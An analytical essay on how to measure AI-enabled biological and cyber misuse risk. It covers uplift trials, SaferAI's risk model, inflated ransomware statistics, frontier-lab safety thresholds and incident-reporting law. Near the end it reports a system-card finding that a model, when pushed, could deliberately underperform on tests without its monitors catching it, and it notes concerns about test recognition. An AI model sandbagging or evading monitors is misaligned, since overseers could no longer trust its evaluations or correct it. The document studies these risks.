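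The trial may also have been too short. Eight weeks of half-days isn't long for a beginner, and a determined attacker could spend years. But more time would also help people without AI. If both groups eventually learned to do the work, AI would have made the attackers faster without giving them a new ability.

Participants' inexperience with AI is another possible explanation. METR's essay points out that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use AI well, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though images might have helped the models spot problems. However, Hong and colleagues found that people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. That is some evidence that more practice would not have helped, but it is not strong, because struggling participants may have asked the most questions.

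Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a different way to report null results. Researchers would decide in advance how large an effect would be worrying, then test whether the data rule it out. Their example is a fivefold increase. The Active Site results make an increase that large unlikely for models from mid-2025, but they don't rule out a doubling. The data therefore support the claim that AI probably didn't multiply novices' success by five much better than the claim that AI didn't help.

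A fivefold increase in laboratory success might not mean five times as many attacks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a survey of biology experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good prediction records). They thought that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people would double. This makes sense if many would-be attackers would still fail for other reasons, or if novices account for only part of the risk. These are opinions, though, and the same forecasters had expected AI to help much more in the 2025 trial than it did. Their estimates of the risk moved closer together after they saw the results and one another's forecasts, but that doesn't necessarily make the estimates more accurate.

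### Easier or harder than the real thing

The Active Site participants had advantages over an attacker. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain their own materials, and had no reason to hide. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the core tasks as those necessary to synthesise a virus from scratch, but Hong and colleagues caution that participants did the tasks separately and that the researchers had simplified some of them. Completing all three therefore wouldn't show that a novice could run such a project alone.

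In other ways the trial was harder than real life. Participants couldn't ask a friend, post a question online or study at home, and they had to stop after eight weeks.

Because both groups faced the same conditions, the comparison between them may hold even if the success rates don't, but only if AI helps about as much with the tasks in the trial as with the parts of an attack it left out. If AI were especially good at organising a project, for example, a trial with separate tasks would underestimate its effect. The RAND and Amazon studies cover more of an attack, but only on paper, so neither kind of study can replace the other.

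Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking whether results on one harmless task predict results on similar harmless tasks before relying on them for a dangerous task. Their example of a strong enough link is one that explains only a quarter of the variation. Researchers also can't test whether results on harmless tasks predict success with a real weapon, however many harmless tasks they compare.

### People who asked about dangerous pathogens

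Very little information about real attempts is public. MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had acknowledged that some users asked its models how to make dangerous pathogens. The article also said quite a few scientists consider existing protections sufficient.

A question about a pathogen doesn't establish attempted misuse, because students, novelists and worried parents ask about pathogens too. Anthropic can see the rest of the conversation, which may make the purpose obvious, but outsiders usually can't. Anthropic's published ban totals don't show how many of the banned accounts were connected to biology.

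Even when the intent is clear, the provider may not know whether the person had a laboratory, training or materials. If the model refused, there may be no plan to assess. If it answered, experts could grade its advice, but that would not measure the person's ability to follow it. In the Active Site trial, some people with the right materials in front of them still used the wrong ones.

The reported requests don't give a success rate, because there is no public count of serious attempts. The lack of a known attack doesn't establish that rate either, since a failed attempt may make nobody ill and so leave no victim to report it.

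## Attempts and successes in estimates of cyber risk

Cyberattacks happen often enough for researchers to estimate both how many people try and how many succeed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a December 2025 report by the research organisation SaferAI and co-authors, does this for nine kinds of attack. Each estimate multiplies four numbers:

*expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success*

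The result is an average yearly loss in US dollars, unlike Anthropic's additive score for banned accounts, which has no unit.

### Why attempts and harm can move apart

Suppose 100 attackers each make ten attempts a year. If 1% of the 1,000 attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $1 million, the expected harm is $10 million a year.

AI then attracts 200 newcomers, who also make ten attempts each. Attempts triple to 3,000, but the newcomers aren't very skilled, so the average success rate falls to 0.4%. That makes 12 successes and $12 million of harm, an increase of 20%.

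| | Attempts | Success rate | Successes | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | $10 million |
| AI brings in newcomers | 3,000 | 0.4% | 12 | $12 million |
| AI makes attacks work better | 1,000 | 3% | 30 | $30 million |

Someone who counted only attempts would conclude that the danger had tripled, while someone who looked only at the success rate would conclude that attacks had become 60% less effective and miss the rise in victims.

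The success rate can fall even if nobody gets worse at hacking. The original 100 attackers could still succeed ten times while the newcomers succeed twice in 2,000 attempts. If the newcomers also pick smaller victims and each success costs the victim only $100,000, the total harm is $10.2 million, barely more than the $10 million without AI.

In the last row, only the success rate changes. Harm triples, but a count of attempts stays exactly where it was.

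### How the model breaks an attack into steps

SaferAI calculates an attack's chance of success from steps in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, such as getting into a network, running code there and moving to other computers. An expert estimates the chance that each step works if the previous one did, and the model multiplies these chances.

An attack with five steps that each work 40% of the time succeeds about 1% of the time (0.4^5). If AI raises every step to 50%, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time, so modest help at each step is enough to produce the last row of the table. Doubling one step's chance of success, from 40% to 80%, would only double the attack's chance of success.

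The model treats each step as either a success or a failure, and the attack succeeds only if every step does. This kind of model can't represent a partial success, such as when UAT-10147 got usernames and computer names from a Vietnamese government server without any confirmed takeover.

The estimate also depends on where an attempt begins. In some scenarios, SaferAI assumes that the preparation has already worked, and accounts for people who fail at it by lowering the number of attempts. The man whose ransomware crashed on his own laptop might not count as having made an attempt. Most of the banned accounts in Anthropic's study were used to prepare for attacks, so we can't simply use the number of banned accounts as the number of attempts in the formula.

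### Estimating a world without AI

The model measures uplift against a baseline in which attackers have no AI or get almost nothing from it. SaferAI took its baseline figures from news reports, government agencies, police and security companies, mostly from before attackers used AI widely. A cybersecurity expert then reviewed each baseline.

SaferAI acknowledges that the data are poor. Victims often don't disclose attacks, and the little that attackers publish is mostly about their successes. Figures on how often each step of an attack works for a given kind of attacker and defender are rare.

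Missing failures can distort the model even when its estimate of total harm is right. Suppose there were 1,000 attempts and ten successes, but the records contain only 100 of the attempts, including all ten successes. An analyst would calculate a success rate of 10% instead of 1%. The expected harm would still be correct, because the undercount of attempts cancels out the inflated success rate. But the analyst would conclude that better attacks could multiply the harm by ten at most, when they could multiply it by up to 100.

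### What the experts had to estimate

SaferAI linked the four factors to two sets of hacking tests for AI models, Cybench and BountyBench. It told experts that an AI model could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty, then asked how attackers with unrestricted access to that model would do. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two.

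Nine of the 43 invited cybersecurity experts took part. They worked on one scenario, ransomware against small companies, first separately and then again after discussing their answers. That scenario alone has ten factors, each estimated at five levels of AI ability, so every expert had to produce 50 sets of numbers per round.

Doing this for all nine scenarios would have taken far too long, so for the other eight, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values. A computer then drew many random values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them to produce a spread of possible losses rather than a single figure.

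The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the harm per attack, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't go above 100%, while the number of attackers has no obvious ceiling. But the experts also disagreed more about quantities when the AI model was more capable, which probably reflects real uncertainty about the effects of a model that is good at hacking.

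Claude had the same difficulty. In the scenario that both Claude and human experts estimated, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply in the total risk, so the experts' estimates of how much AI increases that risk were far higher than Claude's, in some comparisons over ten times as high.

That should make us cautious about the results for the other eight scenarios. It also means the number of attempts may be harder to estimate than the chance of success.

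### Seven scenarios out of nine

SaferAI estimates that the best AI models of October 2025 raised the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was in phishing by amateurs. The estimated risk was even higher in a second version where AI can solve every task in both sets of tests.

SaferAI chose only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so "seven out of nine" isn't the share of all cyberattacks that AI makes worse. The study's largest increase, for phishing, is also weakly supported, because it depends on two sets of tests that don't measure how well a model can trick people.

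None of the four factors was consistently the most important. The number of attempts per attacker was not the largest contributor in any scenario. Claude explained this by saying that attackers who try more often are more likely to get caught, and that many lack the equipment to do so.

Two of the scenarios are realistic versions of the invented example, and in both, success rates alone would give the wrong idea of how expected harm changed. In one, moderately skilled criminals buy stolen logins and use them to take data. AI did not improve their estimated chance of success, but the number of attacks rose enough to increase the expected harm. In the other, which involves ransomware against large companies, the chance of success rose but the expected harm fell, partly because Claude estimated lower ransom payments.

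The other scenario with lower risk was espionage by the most capable states. Claude argued that current AI tools would mislead and hinder such attackers. That is plausible, since the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign had to deal with Claude's false reports.

But SaferAI points out that the decreases may also come from how Claude handled uncertainty. Suppose that without AI, 95% of successful attacks cost $1 million and 5% cost $20 million, for an average of nearly $2 million. An estimator who thinks AI changes nothing, but gives a narrow range around $1 million, has accidentally cut the estimate of expected harm almost in half. I wouldn't take these two results as evidence that AI makes skilled attackers less dangerous.

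SaferAI advises against using its exact numbers for decisions at this stage, which seems right because they depend so much on who does the estimating. The formula's structure is more useful than its totals. If one person thinks AI will add $2 million of harm and another thinks $20 million, they can use the formula to find out whether they disagree about newcomers, success rates or the size of the damage.

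### The paper that called 80% of ransomware AI-driven

In April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues wrote in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". Two of the four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at the security company Safe Security.

The exact figure was 80.83%, or 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks. It includes every attack by groups that the paper describes as using AI, whether or not AI played a part in that attack. If a gang once used a chatbot to edit an email, all of its attacks that year could count as AI-driven.

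The evidence that these groups used AI at all was sometimes thin. For Akira, which accounts for 314 of the attacks, the paper cites a web page whose title describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", but the attacks counted took place in 2024. The paper also gives WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks, though both date from 2017 and spread by ordinary automation.

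The total is also a problem. The 2,272 attacks belong to eight groups. In another table, Siegel and colleagues list ten groups, whose 2024 attacks add up to exactly 2,811. So 80.83% seems to be the eight groups' share of the attacks by those ten, leaving out every other ransomware group in the world. The heading of the ten-group table describes all ten as "AI associated", which by the paper's own method would make the share 100%.

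Counting only attacks by groups whose ransomware several research teams think AI helped to write would lower the share from 81% to 2.6%. FunkSec, with 74 attacks, is the only such group on the list. The lower figure isn't a good estimate either, because other gangs may have used AI without anyone noticing. But such a large drop from changing the definition shows that the original figure provided little information about ransomware.

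News coverage then stated the claim more strongly. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) reported that more than 2,272 attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence" and that the statistic "isn't theoretical".

Kevin Beaumont, who also criticised Anthropic's report on the espionage campaign, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". He said it gave no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as using AI, and that this was untrue of many groups he monitors. Marcus Hutchins said he had laughed at the title and laughed harder at the method. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), MIT Sloan took the paper down and posted a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews".

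Siegel told reporters that the team was working on a new version as fast as it could. He said the main points were that the use of AI in ransomware is increasing, that people should find a way to measure it, and that companies can prepare now. These points are reasonable but much more modest than the paper's subtitle, *When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven*.

The paper treated the attackers' supposed use of AI as the reason for the attacks. This is a different mistake from counting failed attempts as successes, because many of the 2,811 attacks probably did hurt someone. LockBit, the largest group on the paper's list, was already behind a large share of the world's ransomware in 2022, so it didn't need recent AI models to find victims.

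### Another 80%, from a survey

In October 2026, CBS News reported a similar figure under the headline *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026). The figure comes from Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026), for which a polling company surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals.

THE Journal's *Ransomware Attacks Move Beyond Enterprise Systems to Theaten Employees' Families* (2026) explains that the 84% figure combines the 40% of respondents who reported an AI-based attack with the 44% who reported that attackers had exploited the victim's own AI systems. Attackers can exploit those systems without using any AI themselves, so the relevant figure for how often criminals use AI is closer to 40% than to 84%.

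Even the 40% is a share of respondents rather than of attacks. The two can differ, since Semperis reports that 69% of respondents had been targeted more than once in a year, yet Semperis's website says that "84% of attacks weaponized AI in some way". Respondents also had to know whether their attacker had used AI, which professional investigators with access to the files often can't tell. Semperis sells products that protect against these attacks, so it has a commercial interest in a high number.

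*Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (Palmer, 2026) reports another survey, which asked victims directly about uplift. But victims saw only the attack that happened, so they cannot compare it with the same attack without AI.

### Why the failed attacks matter

The Semperis survey included only organisations that had suffered a disruptive ransomware attack. THE Journal notes that the survey therefore can't measure how likely an attack is. It also can't show whether AI helps attacks succeed, because that would require data on attacks that failed.

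Suppose there are 10,000 attempts and 100 of them succeed, 40 with AI and 60 without. A survey of the victims would find AI in 40% of attacks. What this means depends entirely on how many of the 10,000 attempts used AI:

| Attempts with AI | Success rate with AI | Success rate without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | 0.7% |
| 4,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 8,000 | 0.5% | 3% |

The survey result is 40% in all three rows. In the first, attacks with AI succeed six times as often as attacks without it. In the second, AI makes no difference to the success rate, and in the third, attacks with AI succeed much less often.

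Even a complete count of failures wouldn't fully settle the matter. The AI users in the third row might be mostly beginners who would have done even worse without AI, so an analyst would have to compare attackers of similar skill with similar targets.

Incident reports very rarely contain enough information to separate attempted AI misuse from misuse that would have worked. Bengio and colleagues write that there is now more evidence of AI in real cyberattacks, and point to analyses by AI companies which indicate that criminals and state-linked groups use it. Such evidence shows that attackers use AI, but it usually comes without a matching set of attacks that didn't involve AI. Bengio and colleagues also describe the harm from scams, fraud and blackmail with AI-generated content as well documented, but say there is limited systematic data on how common and how serious it is.

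Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may lock in measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, people may get hurt in the meantime. The withdrawn paper illustrates the first risk, since it urged executives to act decisively on a number that meant very little. Even so, an estimate with an honest range, such as "AI probably adds between 20% and 200%", can justify some precautions without waiting for an exact figure.

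### What the wrong count does to a threat model

A threat model describes who might attack, what they want and how they would do it. Companies use threat models to decide which defences to build, so a mistake about who is dangerous can do more harm there than in a headline.

Suppose 900 novices and 100 experts each attempt ten break-ins. Novices succeed 0.1% of the time and experts 10%. An AI provider catches 80% of the novices, who make obvious requests, but only 20% of the experts. Investigators later confirm six of the novices' nine successful break-ins and six of the experts' 100.

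| What someone counts | Novices | Experts | Experts' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Banned accounts | 720 | 20 | 3% |
| Confirmed break-ins | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| All break-ins | 9 | 100 | 92% |

Experts cause 92% of the break-ins, so the provider would prevent very little harm by concentrating on refusing crude requests for malware. It might choose that policy if it judged attackers by the banned accounts, because the typical banned user is a beginner.

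Confirmed break-ins are a better guide to cyber risk than attempts, but they still understate the importance of experts by about half. Telemetry also understates it. Confirmed cases include too many extortionists and too few spies, because extortionists have to contact their victims to get paid, while spies hope to go unnoticed.

Novices look harmless in this invented example, but that could change. If AI raised their success rate from 0.1% to 2%, they would cause 180 break-ins, more than the experts. A provider has good reason to watch for signs of such a rise, as long as it doesn't treat the number of novices as a measure of the damage they do now.

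The choice of scenarios can introduce the same bias into a careful model. SaferAI favoured attacks with a long historical record, which are those that victims and investigators have noticed. It also left out combinations it considered unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. That makes sense for a world without AI, but a model that excludes these attacks can't show that AI has made them possible.

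SaferAI tested a milder version of this idea by comparing small and large targets. For ransomware, it found no clear sign that AI leads criminals to attack bigger companies. For infrastructure, it estimated that stronger AI would draw more attackers to large facilities, but that successful attacks would rise less there than at small ones. Under these estimates, counting only attackers would overstate the increase in damage at large facilities.

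An analyst could correct for missing cases by estimating how many attacks of each kind go unnoticed. In the invented example, investigators confirm 6% of the experts' break-ins, so six confirmed cases imply 100 break-ins. In practice nobody knows that percentage, and the same six cases would imply 200 break-ins at 3% or 50 at 12%.

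## What company safety thresholds measure

AI companies have to choose safeguards for a new model before anyone can misuse it. The largest have written safety frameworks, most of which work the same way. The company describes a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and tests each new model for it. If a model has that ability, which is called reaching the capability threshold, or comes too close for the company to be sure, the company adds stronger safeguards. These can include filters that block dangerous answers, limits on who may use the model, and tighter security to prevent theft. Anthropic calls one such set of safeguards ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3.

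A safety threshold concerns what a model could do for any user, so a model can cross one before anyone has tried to misuse it. A provider bans a user, by contrast, for what that user tried to do.

The commitments have become looser. Anthropic used to promise that it would reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations "unilaterally", because if only careful companies paused, the least careful would set the pace. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, analysts at GovAI, an AI governance research group, prefer this honesty to promises that a company won't keep, but they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their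 own commitments.

### Capability, uplift, attackers and harm

The wording of a threshold determines what evidence could show that a model has crossed it. The table compares Anthropic's current policy with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI has two levels. It describes High as amplifying existing routes to severe harm and Critical as opening up new ones.

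| Threshold | Capability | Uplift | Attacker | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Help make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it | "significantly help" | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | "serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic, new weapons | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | Compared with the best AI of 2023 | "well-resourced team" | Potentially as bad as COVID-19 or worse |
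| OpenAI High, biology | Help create a known threat | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "novice" | Severe |
| OpenAI High, cyber | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the finding and use of flaws | Removes limits on the scale of attacks | Not specified | Not specified |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Build "functional zero-day exploits" without human help, or plan and carry out whole new attacks | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
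| Google DeepMind, biology | Not specified | "uplift" | Low to medium resources | "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Help with "high impact cyber attacks" | "sufficient uplift" | Not specified | "additional expected harm at severe scale" |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, so even a repeat of the 2025 espionage campaign wouldn't by itself put a model over any of the policy's thresholds. The company still tests how well its models can hack, and it covers cyberattacks in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for California's AI law.

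The biological thresholds mostly measure uplift, which is the subject of the last of the four questions, whether AI made the difference. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber is closer to the second question, whether the tool works, so it is much easier to prove that a model has crossed that threshold. If a model builds a working zero-day exploit in a laboratory, OpenAI has direct evidence. Proving that a model significantly helps a novice make a biological weapon would require comparing novices with and without the model, on a task that nobody can responsibly let them finish.

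Measuring uplift also requires a baseline. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses the AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline is better than a moving one, even if the date seems arbitrary. If each company compared its new model with its competitors' latest ones, every company could truthfully report that its model added almost nothing, while all the models together became far more dangerous.

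Words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" leave a lot to judgement. A rough estimate from the Active Site trial is that AI multiplied novices' success at a typical laboratory task by 1.4, and it isn't clear from either company's wording whether that is enough to cross its threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

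None of this wording refers directly to how many people attempt an attack. Google DeepMind's comes closest, because it refers to expected harm, which depends on how many people try as well as how many succeed.

### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It said it hadn't determined whether the model had crossed the threshold for helping people who have basic training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model, but could no longer do so.

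That was enough because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as it stood that month, allowed a model to be released with the ordinary safeguards only if it was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic lacked evidence that Claude Opus 4 was that far away, so it didn't need evidence that the model could help someone make a weapon to rule out the ordinary safeguards.

The evidence Anthropic had pointed towards some uplift. In one trial, small groups of people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63% on average, and those with only the internet scored 25%, a ratio of about 2.5. The trial didn't test laboratory work. The Active Site trial began the following month, too late to inform the decision, and its results don't settle whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

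Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision and, for the first time, treated a model as High capability in biology and chemistry. It had warned in June that its models were approaching this level. The model, described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* of 17 July 2025, could research a subject in many steps, use a web browser and run code. OpenAI's tests were mostly written problems, such as working out why an experiment had failed, so they measured the model's knowledge more than its effect on a novice.

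OpenAI used the same reasoning for GPT-5 in August. It wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had chosen to be cautious.

Both companies had good reason not to wait for proof. Activating safeguards too early means that a model refuses some biologists' legitimate questions, but a company that activates them too late may have helped someone start an epidemic. This caution makes the labels easy to misread. Neither "ASL-3" nor "High" meant that the company had established that its model could help novices make weapons.

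By September 2026, Anthropic was more definite, judging that Claude Mythos 5.1 had crossed the lower of its two biological thresholds, which means the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon. Anthropic's doubts were now about the higher threshold, which covers new weapons. In June, it had called its judgement that Mythos 5 fell short of that threshold "much less clear" than for earlier models. Doubt about the lower threshold had been enough to trigger the full safeguards in 2025. Despite its doubts about the higher one in 2026, Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't crossed it, although it restricted access to the model's strongest biology abilities.

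### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

OpenAI's cyber decisions in 2026 began with similar doubt but ended with a firmer finding. It had judged an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, below Critical. OpenAI said the model could find flaws and produce pieces of exploits but failed in tests to carry out a whole attack by itself.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for its next model, Astra, after a few days of tests. It tightened its security at once and paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new rules.

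OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reports that Astra met the threshold, making it the first model OpenAI had designated Critical. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 recent flaws. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days while taking it. In exercises led by experts, Astra also broke through the protections of a hardened web browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

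This is much better evidence than either company had in 2025, because the exploits worked. It still doesn't quite match the threshold's wording, which refers to "many" hardened critical systems. The published examples cover one browser and one operating system in detail. OpenAI had to infer that Astra could do the same on other systems, which seems reasonable because the model found two unknown flaws during a test of something else.

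Tests by AISI, a UK government body, added independent support in December. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network whose designers had not deliberately left any way in. According to the title of the accompanying blog post, both models solved it. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test.

OpenAI released Astra two days after classifying it as Critical. Its framework requires stronger safeguards for a model at that level, and OpenAI judged that Astra's were good enough. The classification therefore measures the model's ability, while the danger to the public also depends on whether the safeguards work.

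The latest decision came with Astra's successor on 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that both versions of GPT-6.2 meet the Critical threshold for cyber and the High threshold for biology. Mowshowitz doubts that they should be rated Critical for biology, but isn't confident about this.

### Why many attempts don't put a model over a threshold

Suppose two companies offer the same open-weight model, one to a million people and the other to 100 million. If one user in 100,000 tries to build a weapon with it, the first company sees ten attempts and the second sees 1,000. The model gives the same answers on both websites, so anyone who treated attempts as proof of capability would wrongly conclude that it was more dangerous on the second.

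Counts of attempted misuse measure demand and, like counts of bans, depend on how closely the provider monitors use. A burst of requests can even be a sign that the model isn't helping much, because someone who gets a working program on the first try has no reason to ask again.

A company still has good reason to respond to a rise in attempts. Anthropic's biological threat model in 2025 involved large numbers of people getting access to a model without safeguards, so the number of people trying to get around the filters affects how much harm would follow if one of them succeeded. A rise in attempts could therefore justify stronger filters, but it would not show that the model has become more capable.

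A successful attack can show that a model has at least the abilities the attack required. If Claude did most of the work in the break-ins of 2025, it was capable of such work, even if laboratory tests suggested otherwise. But to conclude this, an investigator would need evidence that the break-ins happened and that the model did the important parts.

### Why an absence of attacks doesn't keep a model below one

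A model can also have reached a threshold even though nobody is known to have succeeded with it. Suppose 20 people try to use a model for an attack, and the model is good enough that half of them would succeed with its help. The provider's safeguards stop 90% of the attempts, and investigators discover 30% of successful attacks. Each attempt then has a 1.5% chance of becoming a known successful attack (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the chance that none of the 20 does is 74%.

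If the model were useless to attackers, the chance of seeing no attacks would be 100%. An analyst who initially thought the model equally likely to be useless or dangerous, and then saw no attacks, should lower the probability that it is dangerous from 50% to about 42%. That is a small change, given that many people would find a record of no attacks reassuring.

Without the safeguards, ten of the 20 would have succeeded. This is why OpenAI and Anthropic run many of their tests on versions of a model with the safeguards removed. If they tested only the version with safeguards, they could mistake the safeguards' effect for a lack of capability and conclude that the model didn't need them.

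Safeguards can also change between versions. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no distinct jump in the model's biological capabilities. But with the outer filters switched off, an early version refused one kind of dangerous request less often than earlier models had, and did so only rarely. OpenAI corrected this before release, and versions with all the safeguards refused these requests throughout testing. Without the correction, if the outer filters had also failed, attackers could have got further with GPT-6.2 than with earlier models, even without a distinct jump in its capabilities.

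A clean record also describes models that newer ones have already replaced. OpenAI released its first model at the High level for cybersecurity in February 2026 and its first at the Critical level in September. Even if nobody had carried out a serious attack with the February model, that would have been weak evidence about the September one.

### The dispute over observed misuse

OpenAI and Anthropic base their thresholds mainly on tests before release. OpenAI points out that it published its first framework in December 2023, well before models came near these levels, so that it could plan its response in advance. For Anthropic's threshold on new biological weapons, waiting for real cases would mean waiting for an event on the scale of a pandemic. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer false alarms to missed dangers, which also favours acting on tests.

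In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, SaferAI and its co-authors object that this approach measures capability, which they call an imperfect proxy for risk because harm also depends on the attackers, their targets and the path between them. A company that measures only capability can't tell how much its safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they reduce it enough. SaferAI would rather have governments set limits on expected harm, estimated partly from evidence about real attacks.

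Tests can overstate the danger, as they may have done in biology, where models did very well on written questions but helped novices much less in the laboratory. They can also direct attention to the wrong danger. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber covers zero-days and new kinds of attack on well-defended systems, but in SaferAI's estimates, the largest increase in harm came from amateurs sending phishing messages. Those estimates are uncertain, but if they are roughly right, a model could do a great deal of damage without coming near the Critical threshold.

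Vaccaro and colleagues share some of these criticisms. They support testing before release but want the tests to include human participants. They find that companies measure uplift too differently for their results to be compared. They also warn that scores on safety tests often rise because a model has become more capable overall.

Tests can also understate what a model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without getting caught. OpenAI hasn't reported that Astra did this in its real assessments. But Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, and worries about hidden underperformance. Evidence from real attacks would help catch this error, for example if a model that seemed weak in testing was then used in a string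 of successful break-ins.

The case for relying on tests is very strong in biology, where there are almost no real attacks to learn from and one could be catastrophic. The case for real-world checks is stronger in cyber, where attacks happen every day. A company could record what it predicts from tests of each model, then compare those predictions with confirmed attacks that investigators later link to the model. This wouldn't delay a release, and after several models it would show whether the tests had measured the right abilities. Anthropic already collects some of the evidence needed, since it uses intelligence about real threats to judge whether people can get around its safeguards.

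At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final judgement on the evidence. The policy makes an outside review mandatory only if a model reaches the threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. A biological finding alone doesn't trigger a review, although a trust that oversees the company can request one. GovAI's analysts note that the new reports still rely largely on what the company chooses to say about itself. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged a related problem in February, writing that ruling out that a model had reached the AI research threshold required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

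### What companies must report

Governments could collect some of the missing evidence by requiring companies to report serious attempts at misuse, including those that failed. Neither California nor the European Union generally requires this.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police. The law defines four kinds of incident:

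- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- Harm results from a "catastrophic risk".
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

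Only the last can occur without harming anyone, and it concerns the model's behaviour rather than a user's. A person who asks a model for help making a biological weapon and makes no progress hasn't caused a critical safety incident, however clear their intent.

Many successful attacks don't qualify either. A catastrophic risk under SB 53 involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For cyberattacks, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. The 2025 espionage campaign happened before the law took effect, and it probably wouldn't have counted anyway, because people approved its main steps and nobody has reported damage on that scale.

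The EU's rules cover less extreme harm. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment.

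Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the Act. The Code adds deadlines for a company's first report of an incident: two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other kinds of harm. Because the Code lists cybersecurity breaches separately, a company might have to report a successful break-in even if the victim doesn't yet know what it lost, but it wouldn't have to report the same attack if the target's defences had stopped it.

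Under the Code, a company that reports a serious incident should include related patterns it noticed while monitoring the model, such as data on near misses. If no serious incident follows, the company doesn't have to report the near misses. If the criminals behind the zero-day exploit that Google found in May 2026 had built it with a company's model, and Google had stopped them before they used it, neither set of rules would have required the company to report the attempt as an incident.
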